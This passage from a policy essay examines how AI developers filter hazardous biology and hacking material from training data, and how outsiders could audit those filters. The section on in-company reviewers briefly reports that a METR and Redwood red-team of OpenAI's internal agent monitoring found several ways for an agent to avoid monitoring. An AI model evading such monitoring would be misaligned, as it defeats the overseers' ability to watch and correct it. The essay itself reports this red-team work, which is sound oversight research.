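| EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Filtering methods | Not specified | Not specified | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
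| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | AI Office | If the filter is one of the safeguards | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary, since 2025 |
| California AB 2013 | Everyone | Whether the developer modified the data, and why | No | No | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Everyone, with redactions | Only if the developer includes them | No | No | January 2026 |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish how many documents its hazard filter removed. That number would be almost useless to an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues published theirs.

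### What Moonshot disclosed about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's October 2026 announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro included a measurement of what the removal achieved, which none of these laws requires. According to Maier, the company noticed that its model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had intended to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed material from both stages.

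Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", the company's previous flagship. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, says Moonshot did not repeat pretraining. The filtering therefore affected only what the model learned later, although news reports that Moonshot had filtered its "training corpus" could give the impression that it had filtered the pretraining data. Anything about hacking that K3 had picked up in pretraining was still there, so the argument that a model can't reveal what it never learned applies only weakly to this case.

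Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test. The model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and must exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run arbitrary code. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have their usual defences switched on. The model has three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four scores, each of which corresponds exactly to a whole number of tasks out of 21.

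| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

A larger test could produce the same percentages. But if there were only 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The much larger rise from K3 is harder to attribute to chance. Further training added 12 tasks to the score without the removal and 10 with it, so on these figures the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain.

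Moonshot says it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. It seems to have met that aim, since it reports that people could already download a rival model that scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro. But because that model was available, the removal did little to limit what an attacker could get from open models in general.

Because the announcement doesn't describe the training data, outsiders can't tell how Moonshot defined security-related material, how much it removed, or how much of that was useful only to defenders. The published comparison measures attacks, so it doesn't show whether the model also became worse at repairing software. Now that Moonshot has released the weights, anyone can test the filtered model. To check the comparison, they would also need the unfiltered version, and publishing that would defeat the purpose of the removal.

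Moonshot could fill most of these gaps with little risk of helping anyone break into a computer. It could publish the number of tasks in the test, the share of data it removed, and the two versions' scores on defensive work.

### Why developers can't simply publish the deletions

A complete list of deletions, however, would help attackers. Nearly every document on it is already public, but the useful ones are often hard to find, and the list would remove much of that difficulty. The hypothetical filter removed about ten harmless documents for every hazardous one, so one in 11 documents on its list would be hazardous, compared with one in 1,000 in the corpus. If the list included the classifier's scores, an attacker could start with the documents rated most likely to be hazardous.

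Publishing the classifier would be nearly as risky, because a determined group could afford to run it over a public web crawl and recreate the list. A word list reveals less, but someone trying to get a dangerous page into a training corpus could use it to see which words to avoid. The risk from written criteria depends on how specific they are. An attacker learns nothing from "Methods for making a virus more transmissible", but might learn something from a list of particular techniques. This is presumably why O'Brien and colleagues blacked out their list of topics but published their labelling instructions.

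Publishing counts of what a filter removed carries the least risk. For example, a report that the filter removed 90% of papers on the ecology of bat viruses points to a field of 2,000 papers that anyone could find in a library catalogue. Removal rates for very narrow subjects could still reveal sensitive information, so a developer might have to merge the smallest categories.

Commercial and legal worries about disclosure are harder to tell apart from convenience. Companies don't want rivals to copy their mix of training documents, which affects how good a model is. A deletion log also shows which documents a company once copied. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not. If liability can depend on which copies a company held, its lawyers will be wary of such a log, even if the model never learned from the deleted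 documents.

For a confidential review, these objections mainly affect where it takes place and what the reviewers may carry out of the room.

### Publishing everything about a stand-in

Developers could get round the secrecy by publishing a filter for a less dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues largely did this, using proxy knowledge. Because they released their code, tables and samples, outsiders can find faults such as the blocklist's many false positives on the web and the inconsistent descriptions of its cut-off. Outsiders could not have found either problem in the filters that OpenAI reused for gpt-oss.

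A company could go further and run its own production system on a harmless subject such as medicine, as Rathi and Radford did, and publish every deletion and score. Outsiders could see whether the software favoured long documents, mishandled translations or removed whole specialties. They would learn nothing about the company's criteria for hazardous material, though, and a system that sorts medical text well could still use a poor definition of dangerous biology.

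### Reviewers inside the company

Two of the largest developers have recently given outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

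This kind of access is the most promising existing route to a proper audit. People who have it could read deleted documents without a copy leaving the building, and draw their own samples instead of accepting the company's. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI redacted the criteria from the published report, it could still include the removal and error rates.

It is unclear whether hazard filters are in scope at either company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) shows what such access can achieve on another subject. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. The company has since extended its monitoring.

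A comparable review of a filter would need people with different expertise. The four groups at OpenAI mainly study what models can do, how they might deceive their developers and how they work internally. They would have to bring in virologists to decide whether a paper on viral vectors was harmless, and the virologists would need the same clearance and the same freedom to publish. The company also decides whom to admit, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and a group that objects to the criteria on principle may never be invited.

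### Government institutes

Government staff can examine material that no company could show to a journalist, and some already know this technology well. The UK's AISI helped build the filters in *Deep Ignorance* and published the experiment on viral proteins. The American nuclear agency that helped Anthropic write warning signs for its conversation classifier could presumably check a training-data filter against those signs.

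Most of their published work, however, examines finished models, which takes no cooperation from the developer once the weights are public. The US standards agency NIST estimated the hacking ability of Kimi K3 this way. It had results from only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, so its estimate was less certain than those for other models. Such a test can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether a filter has failed or what harmless material it removed.

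The European AI Office has the strongest legal position because it doesn't need a developer's invitation. The Act lets it demand access to a model, including source code, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. That would include a filter's error rates if the developer had relied on the filter as a safeguard. The Office would find it harder to use this power to investigate deletions of harmless material, since no provision of the Act limits them.

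A government reviewer also brings the risk that Ball and Hackemann describe, because officials who can inspect the criteria in private can also ask for additions without the public knowing. A public log of how often the criteria changed, and at whose request, would make such secret requests harder.

### Letting outsiders query the filter

A developer could also keep the filter on its own servers and let researchers send it documents. The hepatologist would submit 200 abstracts from her field and learn how many the filter would remove. She wouldn't need to see the corpus, the criteria or anyone else's papers, and the developer wouldn't have to say whether it holds copies of her papers.

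An attacker could rebuild the list of deletions by asking about one paper after another. They would start with a shortlist, such as the 2,361 papers that Sharma and colleagues found by keyword search. If each approved user could submit 500 papers a day, checking that shortlist would take five days, while checking all of PubMed, which has nearly 40 million records, would take more than 200 years.

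The developer could therefore report totals instead of individual decisions. Even totals leak if a user may repeat the question. She could submit 200 papers, remove one, submit the remaining 199 and see whether the count fell. Statistical agencies have a remedy for this called differential privacy, which adds a small random error to each answer:

reported count = true count + random error

The developer chooses a privacy setting, ε (epsilon), and draws the error from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. A smaller ε means more error and more protection. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8 papers, or 1.4 percentage points in a batch of 200. A hepatologist who wants to know whether the filter removes 5% or 50% of the papers in her field would hardly notice an error of that size.

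One such answer can change the attacker's odds that the filter removed a particular paper by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If he began with even odds, he could end up no more than 62% sure. The protection weakens with each answer that includes the same paper, because the settings add up. Ten such answers allow a factor of e^5, or about 148, so the developer would have to limit the total number of questions about each paper, including questions from different users who might be working together.

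Measuring recall this way is more awkward because someone has to submit hazardous documents. A trusted institute could submit material it already holds, and everyone else could use proxy knowledge.

Query access leaves a large gap, because a company could let researchers query a lenient version of the filter and train its model on data filtered by a stricter one.

### Records that a developer can't quietly change

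A developer could close part of that gap by publishing, before training, a cryptographic hash of a package containing its word list, classifier, criteria and threshold. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same string. The hash would reveal nothing about the package's contents. A reviewer who later received the package could compute the hash again and confirm that the developer hadn't changed anything since publishing it.

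The same idea works for millions of individual decisions. For each document, the developer writes a line that identifies it and records whether the filter kept or removed it, then hashes that line. The developer joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It publishes only this last hash, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove what it recorded for one document, the developer reveals that document's line and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For the 410 million documents in the main corpus of *Deep Ignorance*, each proof would need 29 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

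Each line must also contain a long random number. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the format could guess a line, such as "hepatitis B abstract, removed", hash it, and compare the result with a hash the developer had revealed in an earlier proof.

In an audit, the developer could publish the tree's root, and the auditors would then draw 400 document numbers at random. The developer would show them those documents, with the proofs, in a secure room. It couldn't replace an embarrassing deletion with a defensible one, because the replacement wouldn't match the root. The technique is old and takes little computation, and browsers already use something similar to detect fraudulent website certificates.

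A matching record could still be false from the start, because the developer might log one filter and train on the output of another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check in which the developer gives a verifier the training data and copies of the model saved at different points in training. The verifier can then repeat parts of the training and look for signs that the model was trained on that data. This needs far more access than checking a published hash does, so it would suit an embedded assessor or a government institute better than the public.

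### A precedent from images

Outsiders have already audited one training set for material they could not publish or legally look at. LAION-5B, released by the German non-profit LAION, is a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Developers had used it to train image generators. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse material and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

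Thiel began with the images that LAION's own classifier had scored as probably unsafe. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint that survives resizing and small edits. PhotoDNA compared the fingerprints with those of abuse images that child-protection organisations had already identified. He then looked for images similar to the matches and had the Canadian Centre for Child Protection check candidates. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed many of them.

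LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, issued a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The people doing the matching needed only links and fingerprints, and the images stayed with the organisations that had legal authority to handle them.

The audit found false negatives, meaning illegal content that LAION had tried to identify but missed. It could not have found harmless pictures that a filter had wrongly removed. It also depended on LAION's openness, because Thiel could not have searched the same images if a company had trained on them in private.

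Biology has no comparable list of dangerous documents. The law defines abuse images fairly clearly, and trained analysts at recognised organisations apply that definition to one image at a time. Most of the worrying papers in biology are legal, specialists disagree about them, and no organisation has a mandate to rule on each one. The hazard also lies in a text's meaning, so a fingerprint of a paper would miss a lecture that explained the same method in other words. The rewritten lectures in *Deep Ignorance* show how easily a language model can produce such a lecture.

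A fingerprint list would also leak information, because an attacker who obtained it could compute the fingerprint of every paper in PubMed and see which ones matched. Lists of abuse images are less vulnerable because no public catalogue of the images exists. A trusted body could reduce the problem by keeping the biology list on its own servers and answering queries about it, with the same limits as a query service for a filter.

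The prospects are better for DNA and protein data. Companies that make DNA to order already check orders against databases of dangerous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptographic method for doing this without revealing the customer's order or the screening service's database. A developer of a biological model could, in principle, run its training sequences through a similar check and show an auditor the number of matches. Searching for short exact matches works well because a dangerous gene has to keep much of its sequence to function, though AI design tools are making this less reliable.

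## Should an outside body set or approve the criteria?

In February 2026, Pannu told Axios that developers were guessing which data to leave out. She and her colleagues had just published the most detailed plan so far for an outside authority. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, outlined the plan, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gave the details. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the plan, but according to the *Science* article, they had endorsed an earlier appeal for controls on access to biological data. The plan is one group's proposal for those controls.

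The plan covers who may obtain newly created data on pathogens. It wouldn't specify which web pages to delete, so a developer could use only some of it for a text hazard filter.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are separate.

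| Level | What a model could learn | Example | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | A wheat genome | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | The genome of a cassava virus | Managed access, with a log of users |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Measurements of how stable a virus's proteins are in the environment | Users with a verified identity |
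| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Transmission rates for different variants of a virus | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than natural strains | Data on variants that spread better than the natural virus | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their code on the data and take out only results that have been checked.

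In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. She said nobody has counted. Even if she is right, the remaining 1% could include most of the data in virology, because BDL-1 covers the genome of every virus that infects an animal, a plant or a fungus.

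### The Pathogen Data Board

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the detailed rules. A scientist planning an experiment would classify her data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would check her classification by a fixed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. She could appeal decisions to a separate independent body.

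Bloomfield and colleagues base this design on four principles, each a response to a failing they see in earlier research oversight. They want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement. They criticise, for example, policies under which scientists must judge whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the levels are a first draft and want the Board to specify virus families, types of data and quantities.

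They also want a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. They think the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) doesn't qualify because it pays for much of the research it oversees.

The third principle is a guaranteed timeline with a right of appeal. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

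The rules should cover everyone, including private companies. US biosafety rules have mostly been conditions of federal grants, and the draft policy that NIH (2026) released for comment in August would still bind only institutions that NIH supports. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss both grant conditions and a mandatory federal regime. NIH could introduce grant conditions without waiting for Congress, but they wouldn't apply to a company that takes no grants.

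### What a text filter could borrow

Under the levels, the hepatitis B abstract would probably have stayed in the training data. Yu and colleagues measured microRNAs in patients' blood cells, not the properties of viral variants, so their data would belong at BDL-0. A developer could make the same distinction in its labelling instructions by telling labellers to pass general writing about a virus and flag measurements that link its genes to how it spreads or evades immunity. The Board's procedures would also carry over to filters, since a filter's criteria could have a public author, a deadline for decisions and a route of appeal.

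The levels wouldn't work as a complete definition of hazard, though, because they restrict only data on viruses. Data on the bacterium that causes anthrax would fall into BDL-0, and the framework doesn't cover chemical weapons or hacking.

The Board's rules also depend on someone who understands the data to classify it in advance. A virologist can do this because she knows what her experiment will measure, but nobody classifies web pages before posting them. A developer would still need software to apply the rules to hundreds of millions of documents, and it would make the usual errors. A rule about virus families and quantities of data is fairly easy to apply to a dataset but harder to apply to prose, because a single sentence in a news story can summarise a restricted experiment.

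The restriction to new data is another mismatch because text filters work mostly on old material. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, says that trying to remove existing infectious disease information from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. A hazard filter avoids most of that harm because it deletes only the developer's copy. But the public copy can still be used to retrain an open-weight model, a point Pannu made to Axios about biological models.

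### Outbreaks and the authors' own doubts

An essay from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applies the plan to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The essay suggests that much of this research would have produced BDL-3 or BDL-4 data.

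Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and recommended in *Science* that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak. According to the essay, however, a panel would have had to decide in January, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and possibly before the panel had ever met. An automatic rule would be faster. Restrictions on a virus could lapse as soon as health authorities reported a cluster of human cases, and the Board could reimpose them later if necessary.

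Even an instant exception wouldn't help with research done between outbreaks. Pannu told the podcast that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of earlier work on the first SARS virus. Approved scientists could still do such work under the plan, but more slowly, and fewer people might try.

An exception to a text filter would usually come too late. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reported in September that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had passed 7,000 confirmed cases. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes "filoviruses", Ebola's family, so a similar filter could delete new papers on the outbreak. Lifting the restriction in September would not change a model that had finished training in August.

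The framework is also tentative about which data matters most. It assumes that "functional" data, meaning measurements of what a virus does, teaches a model more dangerous skills than gene sequences alone. But it notes that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that its levels would need revision if models can generalise well from large amounts of sequence data.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiment, published eight months later, gives some support to this doubt. Their largest model learned much from viral sequences, which belong at BDL-1, about the effects of mutations in HIV's family but little about those in influenza's, so the right level for sequence data may depend on the virus.

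The National Academies doubt that anyone can identify the risky data points in advance. They argued in 2025 that the main alternative is to exclude large swaths of data, which is more likely to hinder research. Yassif supports controls but also says that how broad they would need to be is unresolved.

Scientists may also have little incentive to cooperate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic who sits on promotion committees, warns that these committees reward open releases and mostly don't credit controlled ones. The warning was about AI tools, but it applies equally to data.

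### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

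In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It concluded that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help people monitor flu strains in nature. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's, and both appeared within months.

The experts changed their minds in about three months, after receiving better information, and supporters of outside review can fairly cite this in its favor. But the experiments had not changed, and a third of the voters still opposed publishing one of the papers, so a different panel could easily have reached a different result.

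The board had also wanted researchers with a legitimate need to receive the missing details, but nobody had a workable system for providing them. That left a choice between publishing the details and withholding them from nearly everyone. Developers who filter training data without offering vetted scientists a less filtered model face the same choice.

### Dual-use rules from 2012 to 2026

The US government issued dual-use policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Critics of the 2017 system complained that its review committee examined very few projects, and in private. *Senate Hearing 117-555* covers whether that committee was applying its definition consistently. In January 2023 the biosecurity board voted for stricter rules. Two federal watchdogs had recently criticised the monitoring of such research, according to The San Juan Daily Star's *Expert panel votes for stricter rules on risky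 virus research*.

A White House order in May 2025 promised new restrictions within a few months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no policy. In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that replaced all four earlier documents and banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work that could have serious consequences for society and is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible.

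The new policy falls short of all four of Bloomfield and colleagues' principles. ASPR, which published it, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that it creates "a single, clear standard". But ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, called the definitions broad and the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research ambiguous. The text supports the complaint, since it defines "dangerous" research as carrying a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes and "potential dangerous" research as work that "could potentially result" in one.

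A single review board will assess potentially dangerous projects, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. But the agencies that fund the research set up the board and make the final decision, and the president's office must approve every agency's plan for carrying out the policy.

The board should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 for some emergency and national security work. The policy has no appeal process. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that projects NIH flagged under a June 2025 pause stay suspended until agencies finish their guidance and review arrangements.

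The policy binds only institutions that receive federal money for life sciences and encourages others to follow it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that officials will consider rules for private research. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country or organisation on a US list of concern, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy therefore gives AI developers no filtering criteria.

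### Ethics boards and access committees

American universities have for decades used institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies on people. Bloomfield and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, say that board members regularly judge the risks and benefits of studies far outside their expertise, and that researchers find the rulings hard to challenge. A panel that ruled on filters for biology, chemistry and hacking would also be judging outside its expertise unless it brought in specialists for each.

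Committee membership causes resentment as well. The National Academies report that federal employees alone decided who could use a major NIH genetic database, and that researchers disliked being excluded. NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health data from volunteers, works faster by approving people instead of individual requests. A researcher's institution signs an agreement, and she takes a course and passes a test. She can then start new studies without waiting for a committee, provided she posts a public description of each one. A developer could vet users of an unfiltered model in the same way.

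These complaints come mainly from people the committees slowed down. The complaints leave out the abuses the committees prevented, which are much harder to observe.

### Why developers shouldn't decide alone

A company that releases an open-weight model benefits if the public believes its filter works, and it loses little if the filter removes harmless virology. But it may also be tempted to filter too lightly, since a model that knows more science is easier to sell. An outside body with no stake in the release could weigh more fairly the risks of removing harmless material and leaving hazardous material in. It could also hear appeals, which no developer discussed so far offers.

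Consistency matters most for keeping hazards out, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest filter. Suppose five developers each have a filter with 98% recall and their misses are independent. The chance that at least one model learns from a particular hazardous document is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If all five developers shared one filter with that recall, the chance would be 2%.

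By the same arithmetic, a shared filter would be worse for scientists. Suppose five separate filters each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly removing most of some small field. All five would remove it only once in 100,000 cases, so a specialist could nearly always find a model trained on her subject. With a shared filter, she would have a 10% chance of finding none. A common standard would also remove one of the easiest ways to find filters' mistakes, which is to compare the decisions of different filters.

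Several research teams have relied on the WMDP benchmark, so their filters aren't independent and already share some blind spots, even without an official standard. An outside body might reduce these blind spots by commissioning new examples from other experts.

### Politics, speed and free expression

Recent events in the United States make political interference a serious worry. NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and judges ordered some of the cuts reversed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. In May 2026, after reports that the health department might cut off federal funding to the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric, ASM called for a transparent process free of political influence. In November AIBS (2026), a biology association, joined 70 other organisations in asking Congress to protect NIH grants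 from political interference. None of these cases involved AI training data, but a government body that wrote filtering criteria would face the same pressures. China's rules already combine safety and political content in one standard.

An outside body would need more than independence from government. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* criticises GISAID, a non-governmental virus database, for cutting off leading projects without justification. The biosecurity board's rules offer better protection. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, members with a conflict of interest step aside, and votes on recommendations are generally public.

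Measures that keep a standard up to date can make capture more damaging. The *Risky Research Review Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, proposed a research security board, an independent agency whose members the president would appoint "without regard to political affiliation". A later bill in Congress would let the board add any category of life sciences research by majority vote. That would be much faster than the 14 months between the White House order and the 2026 policy, but it would also let a few appointees restrict a field without new legislation.

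Whoever sets the criteria needs to be able to update them quickly because, as Pannu told Axios, "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends". A developer can change its filter between training runs, whereas a public body normally has to consult first. Bloomfield and colleagues want regular reassessment, but the history of dual-use policy suggests that governments often miss their own deadlines.

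Free expression is a harder problem for text than for laboratory data. Bloomfield and colleagues warn governments to be wary of restricting data because of concerns about free expression, and their plan applies to data that is not yet generally available. A text filter, by contrast, removes work from training data that is already published and legal to read. If a government required this, officials would decide which lawful publications a model may learn from, and millions of people now get information through such models. The objection is much weaker if an outside body only publishes advice.

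### Options short of approval

An outside body could do useful work without the power to approve every filter.

| Option | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory criteria | Guesswork, and some inconsistency between developers | Developers can ignore the advice |
| Review after the fact | False claims and unnoticed errors | A trained model keeps its gaps |
| Several competing reviewers | Blind spots, and capture of a single body | Developers may choose the most lenient reviewer |
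| A right to contest removals | Harmless deletions that specialists recognise | Missed hazards |

Advisory criteria are the easiest to introduce. Researchers adopted WMDP without any official telling them to. If a body published better criteria, with dated revisions and examples of harmless papers close to the boundary, some developers would probably use them. Others might not, particularly if following them made their models less capable.

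Later review would give the advice some force. Under the 2026 research policy, for example, the board may audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their projects are not dangerous. Those audits can catch only dangerous work that was passed as safe, and the policy provides no similar audit for safe work that was stopped. Reviews of hazard filters should check for both hazardous material that the filter missed and safe material that it removed.

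Using several reviewers is sensible because experts disagree. When Anthropic reported that people had used its models to plan work on bird flu and other pathogens, some security experts were alarmed, but the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of it resembled ordinary virology, according to Pandora Report. Greene and colleagues' random panel of five had a 24% chance of missing a view held by a quarter of experts, but two independent panels would both miss it about 6% of the time. A public body could assign the reviewers at random to stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

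A right to contest removals would help the hepatologist most directly, provided she could find out that the filter had removed her paper. A successful challenge should require the developer to look for the same mistake in similar papers and correct the criteria before its next training run. The right would not help find hazardous documents that the filter missed, because nobody complains that a filter has kept one.
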